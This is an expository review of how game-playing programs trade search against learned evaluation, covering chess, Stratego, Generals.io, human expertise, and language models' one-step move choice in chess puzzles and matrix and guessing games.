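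Which is the better investment depends on how often the player will be used. Let C be the cost of training and t the cost of search for each move. Training ten times as long costs an extra 9C and saves 14/15 of t on every later move, so it pays for itself after

N = 9C / (14t/15) ≈ 9.6 × C/t

moves. If the original training cost as much as searching a million moves, the break-even point is about 9.6 million. A popular chess site could pass that quickly, while a team preparing for one important match would do better to buy more thinking time.

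The exact rate may not hold for other games. Hex has very simple rules, and Jones's best programs matched perfect play on the 9 × 9 board. Training a program to nearly that level took about three hours on one graphics card. Nobody knows how far the strongest chess programs are from perfect play. The result also doesn't show that a searchless chess network could reach the strength of a full engine at an affordable cost.

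Braun's results suggest that search can't easily make up for a network that is too small. A compressed network with about 470,000 parameters, trained on positions from the main run, reached a rating of 2873 with 100,000 simulations per move. The full network did slightly better with only 1,000. In an earlier comparison of two other networks, the smaller one trailed by 176 points when each had 25 simulations per move, and by 258 when each had 250. The extra simulations helped the larger network more, probably because its policy directed them to more useful moves.

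Larger networks need more compute per simulation, so the best size for a searchless player may not be the best size for an engine that searches. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extrapolated from two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. If its findings held for Go and chess, DeepMind could have made AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero stronger for the same training time by using networks up to a hundred times larger. The paper cautions that the findings may not carry over to such different games. It also notes that small networks have an advantage when time is limited, because they can examine more positions.

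### Games with hidden information

In chess both players see the whole position, so a program can score it from the board alone. This isn't possible in poker. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. The player always bets $100 with a winning hand and may bluff with the same bet when holding a losing one. Calling the bet gains $200 if it is a bluff and loses $100 if it isn't.

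- If the player never bluffs, a call loses $100.
- If the player bets with every losing hand too, half of the bets are bluffs and a call gains $50 on average.
- If the player bets with half of the losing hands, one bet in three is a bluff and a call breaks even.

In poker, a player deciding whether to call a bet sees the same thing whether the opponent is bluffing or has a strong hand. The value of calling depends on how often the opponent would have bet with other cards, so a search would have no sound basis for giving the situation one fixed score. A good poker player also has to mix bluffs with honest bets unpredictably, while a chess program can simply play the move with the highest score.

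The best poker programs handle this by reasoning about all the hands that a player could hold given what everyone has seen. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which makes them impractical for some games, such as Stratego. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The pieces have more than 10^33 possible arrangements.

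DeepMind's first strong Stratego program, DeepNash, did not use search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how it learned an approximate Nash equilibrium through self-play. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, the largest online platform for the game. The best Stratego program at that time played without search because no known search method could handle so many possibilities.

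Sokota and colleagues then found a form of search that works in Stratego. Their program, Ataraxos, has a second network that learned from self-play to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples several plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves in each and estimates how good they are. It then makes one small training-style update to its policy, which applies only to the current move. Because the program adjusts its move probabilities instead of always taking the top-scoring move, it can remain unpredictable, which strong Stratego requires.

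In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games took three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses in a program he knew would not adapt. Training cost a few thousand dollars, far less than in earlier attempts. The match can't show how much of the margin came from search, because Niemeijer faced the full program, which also had a better training method than its predecessors.

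A more recent result favours the searchless approach. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to play Generals.io, an online war game in which each player sees only the squares near their own territory. The network outputs a probability for every action, and the program doesn't search. Over two months it won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It also won 189 of 256 games against the player the community regards as the best ever.

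Part of the task is working out where the opponent's base is, and Straka and colleagues found an attention head that seems to track this. After the two armies had met but before the base was visible, the head attended most strongly to the correct 3 × 3 block of squares in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Straka and colleagues didn't intervene on the head, so it isn't clear whether the network's choices depend on it.

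Generals.io suits a searchless player because each turn lasts half a second, which leaves a person almost no time to calculate. But the network's success isn't only due to human slowness, since it also won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, a program that plans with hand-written algorithms. It is an open question whether a well-designed search would make the network stronger.

### Recognition and calculation in people

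Psychologists have long argued about a similar division between recognition and look-ahead in human chess. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search in Time-Constrained Expert Problem Solving* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) examined simultaneous exhibitions by Garry Kasparov, then world champion. He played four to eight strong opponents at once, so he had only a fraction of his usual time for each move. His results corresponded to a rating only about 100 points below his tournament rating. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognizing familiar patterns contributes much more to expert play than looking ahead.

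Braun's measurements give a reason to doubt that conclusion. His program depends heavily on search, yet it lost only 137 points when it was cut from 100,000 simulations to 10,000. Because search has diminishing returns, a player who relied on calculation might also lose only about 100 points with a quarter or an eighth of the time. Kasparov still had time to calculate a good deal, and measuring his strength on recognition alone would have required stopping him from calculating altogether.

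*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined blitz tournaments, where players have less than 5% of the normal time. Performance in blitz accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. So mostly the same people are good at both, as one would expect if fast recognition underlies most of the skill. But this doesn't show that they play nearly as well in blitz. The correlation may also arise because people who calculate well in an hour also calculate well in ten seconds.

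*The Effects of Time Pressure on Chess Skill* (van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) found that ratings predict game results less well as time limits get shorter. It concluded that slow processes such as search matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

A simpler game allows a more direct estimate of how far people plan. *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) fitted a model to people's moves in a version of four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. The model searches a small tree, scores positions by simple features and sometimes omits a feature. Matching more expert players required deeper search and fewer omissions, so practice seems to improve both calculation and recognition. The study inferred depth from the moves people chose, and a different model might divide the improvement between calculation and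 recognition differently.

Beginners seem to calculate very little. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 121 board games related to noughts and crosses and tested more than 1,000 people on them. In one experiment, 238 participants read the rules of games they had never played and estimated how likely each side was to win.

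The model that best fits people's estimates simulates about six complete games. It chooses each move by looking one step ahead and scoring how far the move advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's. This model accounted for 81% of the variation in the estimates, about as much as was possible given the noise in the data. A version that searched about five steps ahead with a more sophisticated evaluation accounted for 65%, and one based on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) accounted for 60%.

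People's estimates were also fairly accurate, accounting for 62% of the variation in the result of perfect play across the 78 games where Collins and colleagues could compute it. The model of these beginners compares only the positions one move away, as the one-ply chess players do. DeepMind's chess network needed billions of Stockfish scores to learn an evaluation that makes this method work well, while the beginners had only the rules and what they remembered from similar games.

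## Language models choosing chess moves in one step

Chess networks receive an exact description of the board, and the program around them usually filters out illegal moves. A general-purpose language model has to infer the position from text alone, and it can output an illegal move.

The model usually receives the position in FEN or PGN notation. FEN describes the board row by row, so "2r3k1" means two empty squares, a black rook, three empty squares, the black king and one more empty square. PGN lists the game's moves from the start, so the model has to compute the current position from them internally.

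Naming a move also takes several tokens, and therefore several forward passes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models on nothing but chess. Their models write each move as four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a marker for special cases such as check. The probability of a move in a given position is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

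P(move) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × p(t₄ | t₁, t₂, t₃)

"One step" here means that the answer contains only a move and at most some formatting. A model that produces a move in four forward passes chooses the piece before the destination, but four passes are too few to write out an analysis.

### Keeping reasoning out of the test

Many language models have a thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Turning it off does not guarantee a one-step answer. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested several models with and without thinking, but every prompt included an instruction to analyze step by step and explain the reasoning. GPT-5 still produced an average of 1,236 tokens per question with thinking off, compared with 9,142 with it on, so the experiment compares shorter reasoning with longer reasoning.

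*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule in its Bullet mode, where the model must give a move directly and the program rejects any response that contains reasoning. This excludes visible reasoning, but some models also reason in text that the user never sees.

The number of output tokens helps show whether a model reasoned before choosing a move. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports this number for every text-generating model tested. Some models used hundreds or thousands of tokens to return a single move, so the counts evidently include reasoning. Five others used 12 to 15, about as many as the move and its required formatting take up. Four of those five had their reasoning set to "low" or "default" rather than "off", so the token count is better evidence than the setting.

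With an open model, a researcher can compute the probability of every legal move and choose the most probable one, instead of having the model generate text. This rules out illegal moves and makes the language model work like a policy network.

Results also depend on whether the model can retry. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested RedPajama 3B, a general-purpose model, on checkmate puzzles. With one attempt, the only condition that tests one-step choice, the model named a legal move in 19.3% of positions. This rose to 50.8% with ten attempts, and to 95.3% when a checker rejected bad moves and listed the legal ones between attempts.

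### GPT-3.5 and the board inside game records

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in 2023, was the first general-purpose model known for playing decent chess, and it did so without written reasoning. It had a Lichess rating of about 1755 and solved 66.5% of puzzles in the comparison by Ruoss and colleagues, slightly more than AlphaZero's policy network without search.

The model was built to continue text, and how well it played chess depended on the notation. It played well when the prompt looked like a PGN record and a move came next. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis by Nicholas Carlini and conclude that the model relied on memorized patterns. They may be right, but memorizing old games would not be enough to solve two thirds of a set of puzzles. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders can't count the overlap the way Ruoss and colleagues did for their own network.

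Using probes, Adam Karvonen found that the activations of a small language model that had learned chess only from transcripts contained the current position, although a model could in principle continue game records without representing a board. The activations also contained an estimate of the players' skill, and editing either the position or the skill estimate changed how the model played.

A language model's estimate of the players' skill complicates any test of how well it can choose moves. The model is trained to predict the next move in recorded games, which is often a bad one when the players are weak. If a prompt looks like a beginner's game, the model may therefore give a beginner's move even when it could have found a better one.

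### Results with a move and nothing else

Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 positions from games between language models. Each prompt contained the position in FEN and the last ten moves, with or without a list of legal moves. The table shows how often each model chose one of Stockfish's top three moves. "Free" means the model could write some reasoning first, and "move only" (Bullet mode) means it answered with just the move.

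| Model | Free, with list | Move only, with list | Free, no list | Move only, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 25.0% | 29.3% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.1% | 22.5% | 18.2% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.7% | 16.1% | 16.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.9% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 15.9% |

A randomly chosen legal move is among the top three 14.8% of the time. Maia-1100, a small network trained to predict amateur players' moves, chooses a top-three move 78.3% of the time.

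Liu and colleagues conclude that forbidding written reasoning severely impairs play. The table supports this for DeepSeek and Qwen when they have the list, but hardly at all for GPT-4.1. Some of DeepSeek's drop may be a formatting problem, because its share of legal moves also fell, from 93.4% to 80.6%.

In Bullet mode, GPT-4.1 named a legal move 74.0% of the time without the list and 98.7% with it, but it found a top-three move slightly less often with the list. Illegal moves therefore can't have been the main reason it missed top-three moves.

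In full games, GPT-4.1 was rated 1583 when it could give only a move and 1686 when it could write first. The random player was rated 1524, which is within the margin of error of GPT-4.1's move-only rating. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B finished below the random player in Bullet mode. Liu and colleagues attribute results like these mainly to forfeits, because a player that repeatedly returns an illegal or unreadable move loses the game.

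Lesort and colleagues tested newer models on 559 Lichess puzzles rated from 400 to 2800. Each prompt contained the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", the FEN, the side to move and all legal moves. They queried the models separately for each position in a puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved only if every move matched the solution.

| Model | Output tokens per position | Puzzles solved | Illegal or unreadable answers |
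|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% | 0.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 944 | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The top five rows are effectively one-step results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite stands out for coming within six points of two models that use at least a hundred times as many tokens. The table compares different models, so it doesn't show how much reasoning would improve any one of them. Lesort and colleagues chose their models partly for low cost, and stronger models might do considerably better in one step.

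Scores also depend on the prompt. The best of six automatic methods for improving prompts raised Flash Lite's score to 33.9%, mostly by adding examples. The same methods produced no clear gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-4o mini, and the prompt that helped Flash Lite most made five of the seven other models do worse. A score from one plain prompt is best read as a lower limit on what the model can do in one step.

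Lesort and colleagues also had some of the models play up to ten moves against Stockfish, from the starting position and from common openings. Flash Lite's median loss per move was 0.08 pawns, and it was never checkmated in 30 games. Memory helps most in openings, so these results probably overstate its playing strength. Qwen3.8 returned no illegal moves in 275 attempts, but Stockfish checkmated it within ten moves in 14 of 30 games.

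### What written reasoning adds

ChessQA has 3,500 questions, which range from listing the pieces on the board to finding the best move in a puzzle. The model gets the position in FEN with no list of legal moves. Thinking mode raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average, and raised GPT-5's from 44.0% to 79.3%. The effect of reasoning could be larger, because the models wrote explanations even without thinking mode.

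Newer models play quite well when they can reason at length. Bhaskar and colleagues rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 with high reasoning effort, on a scale anchored to Lichess blitz. Each model played only 32 games, so the ratings are rough, but they are far above what the one-step results suggest.

Reasoning does not automatically help, though. Shen and colleagues trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned copies on 33,000 puzzles in two ways. One copy learned to give the solution directly. The other learned to write a set of possible continuations in chess moves, with no English, before choosing one. The prompt gave the record of the game so far but no list of legal moves, and the test puzzles did not appear in the training data.

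At every size Shen and colleagues compared, the copies that answered directly solved more puzzles on the first attempt. At the larger sizes, the copies that wrote continuations did better with sixteen attempts per puzzle, so they seem to have produced a wider range of answers without being good at choosing among them.

Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the written continuations include the opponent's replies, which the model often predicts differently from the puzzle's solution. When the researchers replaced those replies with the solution's, first-attempt accuracy improved. The second is that the answer makes up a much smaller share of the training text when a long analysis comes before it, so training puts less weight on getting it right.

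Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model only for a complete solution, then raised first-attempt accuracy substantially. It improved the moves in the written analysis and made the analysis broader but hardly deeper, and the models still struggled with continuations longer than five moves. Shen and colleagues gave this training only to the models that write continuations, so we don't know whether the direct models would have improved as much.

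### One puzzle and three kinds of error

A language model can fail a puzzle because it has lost track of the board, because it misjudges positions, or because it doesn't look ahead. An example from Shen and colleagues shows how the errors differ. The prompt is a record of 67 plies that leads to this position, with Black to move:

2r3k1/1p4p1/p4p1p/4bQ2/Pq6/1P1R2P1/3R2PP/7K

Black has a queen on b4, a rook on c8 and a bishop on e5. White's king is in the corner on h1, shut in by its own pawns on g2 and h2. White has rooks on d2 and d3, and has just moved the queen to f5, where it attacks Black's rook.

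Black can force mate in seven plies. Black's rook goes to c1 with check, and White's best defense is to block by moving a rook from d2 to d1. Black then gives up the queen on e1 with check, and White's rook captures it. Black's rook recaptures with check, White's queen blocks on f1, and the rook captures the queen, giving mate.

**Losing track of the board.** The queen's move to e1 is part of the solution, but it is illegal at the start because White's rook on d2 blocks it. The rook moved there from e2 only two plies before the end of the record. A model that still placed the rook on e2 could play the queen to e1 immediately.

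A model that considers only the present board, or only one reply, could easily choose a capture that loses its queen. In this position, Black's queen can take the rook on d2, and if White recaptures, Black mates along the back row. But White can instead take the rook on c8 with check and capture Black's queen on the next move.

Poor evaluation could also explain the missed mate. If the model follows the right line for four plies and judges the position there, Black has given up a queen and captured nothing. A model that mainly counts pieces would reject the line and move its attacked rook to safety on f8, which is legal and sensible but misses the mate. Deeper look-ahead would hide this error, so poor evaluation and shallow look-ahead are hard to tell apart in practice.

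Of these errors, only an illegal move is obvious from the answer. To separate the others, a researcher can remove possible causes one at a time. Giving the model a list of pieces or legal moves removes most of the need to track the board. Showing it a position from later in the solution reduces how far it must look ahead. If the model finds the mate at the end but not the rook check at the start, it can recognize the mate but not the moves that lead to it.

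Existing results give some evidence for each explanation. Wen and colleagues added a list of pieces to the ChessQA prompts, and accuracy rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Producing that list is itself one of the benchmark's 50 tasks, so having the answer in the prompt could account for up to 2.9 points of each gain, but the rest is probably a real improvement. Even GPT-5 in thinking mode sometimes misread the board. In one question, it mistook a white knight on g6 for one on f6 and based its answer on that error.

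There is also fairly strong evidence that language models evaluate positions poorly. GPT-5 with thinking correctly answered 97% of ChessQA's questions about rules and piece positions. When asked to choose Stockfish's evaluation of a position from five options, it was right only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Qwen3.8's quick defeats with legal moves also suggest poor evaluation, though a lack of look-ahead could explain them equally well.

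In the study by Lesort and colleagues, models often did best on the last move of a puzzle, most clearly in five-move puzzles. This is the most relevant result for look-ahead, because choosing the first move requires anticipating the whole combination, while choosing the last only requires finishing it. However, the final position may also be easier because it offers an obvious check or capture. None of these studies examined whether a general-purpose model internally represents future moves, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

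### Training data and architecture

Tang's experiments make it unlikely that architecture explains the weak one-step results, even though a language model reads a string of characters and has no built-in representation of a board. KinGPT is an ordinary language model with 25 million parameters, small by current standards. It reads a FEN one character at a time and writes out a move. Its training data consists only of 13.4 million positions, each paired with the best move, nearly all from Lichess puzzles.

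Tang compared it with ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained further on chess games, puzzles, commentary and websites. The test used 300 mate-in-one, mate-in-two and mate-in-three puzzles, with 600 positions in total. The models had one attempt per position and were not given a list of legal moves.

| Model | Parameters | Legal moves | Best move found | Puzzles solved |
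|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT | 25 million | 99.5% | 84.6% | 74.5% |
| ChessGPT | 3 billion | 83.7% | 27.9% | 16.1% |
| RedPajama 3B | 3 billion | 19.3% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

ChessGPT is RedPajama with further training on chess text, so the last two rows show what that text added to the same architecture. KinGPT outperforms both, which shows how much more a small model can gain from data that matches the task.

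KinGPT also did better than C1-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that writes about 178 tokens per answer. Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT found the right first move 70.3% of the time, while C1-4B found it about half the time. The two models were tested on different samples of puzzles, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Tang takes these results as a sign that pattern matching explains most of the high scores of chess-trained language models. The test positions do not occur in KinGPT's training data, so the model isn't looking up answers, but they are the same kind of puzzle as the ones it trained on. The comparison shows that a model can score well on puzzles without wider knowledge of chess, but not how the larger models get their answers.

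In other tests, Tang found the larger models to be brittle. Adding a sentence with the current evaluation, such as mate in two, to the prompt raised the share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA 3B but lowered it from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama. ChessGPT's developers had reported that a similar hint raised the model's accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%, but Tang, using a different set of puzzles, found a rise from 27.9% to 30.5%.

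A version of KinGPT trained on positions from Stockfish's games against weaker versions of itself solved 2.1% of the puzzles and named a legal move 28.3% of the time. Tang attributes this to the kind of position in the training data. But this version was trained on 54,681 positions, about 240 times fewer than the version trained on puzzles alone, and the smaller dataset may explain the poor results just as well.

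Larger models provide similar evidence. OpenLLaMA named a legal move in 5.5% of Tang's positions. Tang recounts that another group had trained the same model on positions with Stockfish's best moves and reported legal moves 99.1% of the time. The trained model's rating was about 1530 against the weakest levels of Stockfish, with up to ten attempts per move.

An experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues separates knowledge of the board from knowledge of chess. An early version of QUEEN, their language model connected to a Leela network, avoided a serious mistake on the first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. When they replaced Leela with a complete list of the pieces in text and repeated the training, the figure fell to 9.7%. The second model had the location of every piece, but not what Leela had learned about such positions from an enormous number of games. Both versions write an explanation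 before the move, so these aren't one-step results.

Architecture still makes some difference, as Chessformer's gain from its board representation showed. But KinGPT's lead over a general-purpose model more than a hundred times its size is much larger than that gain. General-purpose models are probably weak at one-step chess mostly because so little of their training rewarded them for finding the best move.

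## Language models in matrix and guessing games

In some games, all players choose once, at the same time, and the game ends. There is no sequence of moves to calculate, but the right choice depends on what the other players will do, and they are also trying to predict everyone else's choices. These games suit tests of one-step choice because a model can answer with one letter or number, and a researcher can often work out the correct answer exactly.

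### The two-thirds guessing game

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Level-k reasoning is a model of how people approach this. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the others, which gives an average of about 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks two thirds of it, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on:

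guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

Levels 1, 2 and 3 therefore pick about 33, 22 and 15. Higher levels pick numbers closer to 0, which is the Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by picking another number if everyone else picks 0.

Guessing 0 is a bad idea against most groups of people. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) lists the averages from four well-known experiments. Players in a laboratory averaged 36.73, so the winning number was about 24.5. A level-2 guess would have been off by about 2, and a guess of 0 by more than 24. In three newspaper contests the averages were 25.47, 22.08 and 18.91. The last average gives a winning number of 12.6, which is close to a level-3 guess. The best guess therefore depends on who is playing, so even a model that can identify the equilibrium has to estimate how far the others will reason.

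### A large payoff that misleads

In the next game, Row and Column each choose A or B. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch, so any predictable choice by either player gives the other an easy reply. In equilibrium both must randomize, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. A player will only randomize if both actions pay the same on average. Let q be the probability that Column plays A. Row gets 3q from A and 1 − q from B, and these are equal when

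3q = 1 − q, so q = 1/4

Let p be the probability that Row plays A. Column gets 1 − p from A and p from B, so p = 1/2. Row mixes 50–50 and Column mixes 25–75.

Row's mix has to keep Column indifferent between A and B, so it depends only on Column's payoffs. Row therefore should not favour A, though most people would probably expect it to because A can pay 3. Raising the 3 to 9 would leave Row's mix at 50–50 and move Column's to 10–90. If Row played A 75% of the time, Column could always play B, and Row's average payoff would fall from 0.75 to 0.25.

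The tempting choice, A, is sometimes the better one, though. If Column flips a coin, A earns Row 1.5 on average and B earns 0.5. As in the guessing game, equilibrium play is safe against a clever opponent but can earn less than another strategy would against a naive one.

### Textbook games and generated ones

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested whether a language model can find such mixes or has only memorized the answers to famous games. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved textbook games perfectly. They then gave it matrices of random whole numbers with no name or story attached. The prompt required only two lists of probabilities, one for each player, so these are direct answers, although writing the lists takes a few dozen forward passes.

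The generated games are zero-sum, meaning that Column loses whatever Row wins. If A holds Row's payoffs and p and q are the two mixes, the quality of an answer is its exploitability:

exploitability = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ

Nie and colleagues measured how far a pair of mixed strategies was from equilibrium. They took what Row could earn with the best reply to Column's strategy and subtracted what Row would earn if Column played the best reply to Row's strategy. This difference is 0 only at an equilibrium. They divided it by twice the range of payoffs and counted a game as solved if the result was below 0.10.

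A zero-sum version of the game above shows how strict this test is. With Row's payoffs unchanged, both players should now play A 25% of the time. If both play A 50% of the time instead, the exploitability is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, or 0.17 after the division, which fails. If both play A 35% of the time, the exploitability after the division is 0.07, which passes.

The table gives the share of generated games solved, by size. "Best of four" means the researchers sampled four answers and kept the least exploitable one.

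| Player | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training, best of four | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| With three solved examples, best of four | 10% | 2% | 0% | not tested |
| Equal probability on every action | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Trained on solutions, best of four | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Trained on solutions, first answer | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |
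| Trained on exploitability, best of four | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |
| Trained on exploitability, first answer | 77% | 50% | 21% | 7% |

About two thirds of random 2×2 zero-sum games have an equilibrium in which each player picks a single action, as many textbook games do. A rule that picks the action with the best worst case, and never mixes, solves 72% of these random games. The model solved 34% with four attempts, so the arithmetic of mixing cannot explain all of its failures on generated games. Giving it the same matrices with and without a familiar name would be a cleaner test of recall.

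Adding solved examples to the prompt cut success on 2×2 games from 34% to 10%. With 50 games per size, a fall this large is unlikely to be chance. Nie and colleagues suggest that the examples led the model to match a template instead of calculating. The kind of example may matter. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) used demonstrations that showed the search and the value of each outcome, and models that followed them handled new payoffs well, including in a lopsided version of matching pennies, a game much like the one above. Those models wrote out their reasoning, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

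A larger model, Qwen3-32B, solved about 1% of the generated games. Only 8% of its answers had the required format, so its score hardly measures strategic ability.

### What training changed

Nie and colleagues trained two versions of the 9-billion-parameter model on fresh 2×2 and 3×3 matrices. One learned to reproduce an exact solver's solutions, while the other received only a reward that rose as exploitability fell. Both then did much better on games larger than any they had trained on. Success on 5×5 games rose from 2% to 61% with solutions and to 37% with the reward, although the three reward-trained runs ranged from 14% to 58%.

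These figures slightly overstate the trained models' ability because they count the best of four answers, and in real use nobody would be there to pick it. On first answers, the solution-trained model solved 33% of 5×5 games and 12% of 7×7 games, against 28% and 10% for the rule that never mixes. Its advantage over that rule is clear on 2×2 games and fairly small elsewhere. Training did clearly help, since the untrained model's first answers solved no 5×5 or 7×7 games.

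There is some evidence that the trained model learned a method. Reordering the rows and columns or adding a constant to every payoff, which shouldn't affect how good an answer is, changed the model's average score by at most about 0.05. Nie and colleagues call this second regime "learned approximate computation" to distinguish it from the lookup that works for textbook games.

The researchers call a third regime output-interface failure. It occurs at around 12×12, where both trained models almost always fail. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the failures, since success stayed at 83% when the researchers padded 3×3 prompts with irrelevant text to the length of 12×12 prompts. They also hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 matrices by adding dominated actions, which are always worse than some other action and so leave the equilibrium unchanged. The solution-trained model solved 95% of these games,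 but only 6% when the extra rows and columns were random, which does change the equilibrium.

So the model had learned to ignore useless actions, which the untrained model could not do. This skill may be simpler than it sounds, because the model could identify the added actions by the size of their numbers. The added rows contained only numbers below the original minimum, and the added columns contained only numbers above the original maximum where they crossed the original rows.

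The term "output-interface failure" fits only part of the evidence. Training on games of up to 5×5 roughly doubled success at 7×7, to 62%, but left the model unable to write a valid list of 12 probabilities, which is an output failure. The model trained on the smaller games wrote valid lists 99% of the time at 12×12 but still failed. A version that learned to write out its working before answering gave valid lists 93% of the time and solved 4%. At that size, the models seem mostly unable to find the strategy.

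Nie and colleagues also expected the reward to transfer better to new kinds of payoffs, for a theoretical reason. For a fixed pair of strategies, changing every payoff by at most d changes the exploitability by at most 2d, but a solver's answer can change abruptly. In matching pennies with stakes of a millionth of a cent, the only equilibrium is 50–50, but with stakes of zero every strategy is an equilibrium and a solver may return "always A". A model that copies solutions has to learn these abrupt changes. In practice the expected advantage didn't appear. On 10×10 games with payoffs drawn from a bell curve, the solution-trained model averaged 44% and the reward-trained one 28%, with enormous variation between runs.

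### Language models in the guessing game

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play the two-thirds game once. These models have no separate thinking mode, but they may have written out some reasoning before guessing, so their guesses may not be direct answers. The strongest models of 2026 seem to have no published direct-answer results in this game.

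Human guesses spread over several levels, while each Qwen model kept giving one or two numbers. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, only widened the spread around those numbers. Guesses generally fell as model size increased from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, except in the 3-billion model. The 32-billion model broke this pattern, answering 44.4 at every temperature.

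The number 44.4 is hard to interpret. If level 0 is an average guess of 50, 44.4 lies between level 0 and level 1, but it is also 100 × (2/3)². Two thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense, and if everybody realizes this, no guess above 44.4 does either. The model might have reasoned soundly for two steps and stopped at the upper limit, or it might have reproduced a number that often appears in explanations of the game. Either way, it would have done badly in the laboratory experiment, where the winning number was about 24.5.

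A low guess does not necessarily reflect deep reasoning. With its parameters compressed to four bits each, the 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.91 on average, which corresponds to roughly level 10. It guessed 44.5 at eight bits and 39.2 at full precision, so the apparent depth came from rounding the parameters.

Teo concludes that models retrieve a level of reasoning associated with a type of game rather than compute one. Most of the support comes from a different game, in which players repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but when the last round was known in advance, it didn't cut its contribution in that round, with one exception that Teo treats as noise. This fits retrieval but doesn't explain where 44.4 came from.

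Teo also cites an earlier experiment in which more capable models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and reports several levels of reasoning in guessing games. Affonso's data include written reasoning, so they show how models play when they can reason first, not how they choose in one step.

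### Telling recall from computation

A model's correct answer to a famous game is weak evidence of strategic skill, because the training text contains many explanations of the answer. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models retrieve and recombine such material for familiar games, and have to compute an answer only when the material offers no template. Researchers can remove the template in several ways.

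One is to change the payoffs. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win or loss between rock and paper counts triple. The familiar advice to play each action a third of the time is now wrong. Let r, p and s be the opponent's probabilities. The three actions earn

rock: s − 3p; paper: 3r − s; scissors: p − r

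All three are equal when r = p = 1/5 and s = 3/5. A good player should therefore choose scissors 60% of the time, even though scissors is the only action not involved in the tripled payoff. A player who reuses the answer from the standard game, or who favors the action that can win the tripled payoff, gets this wrong.

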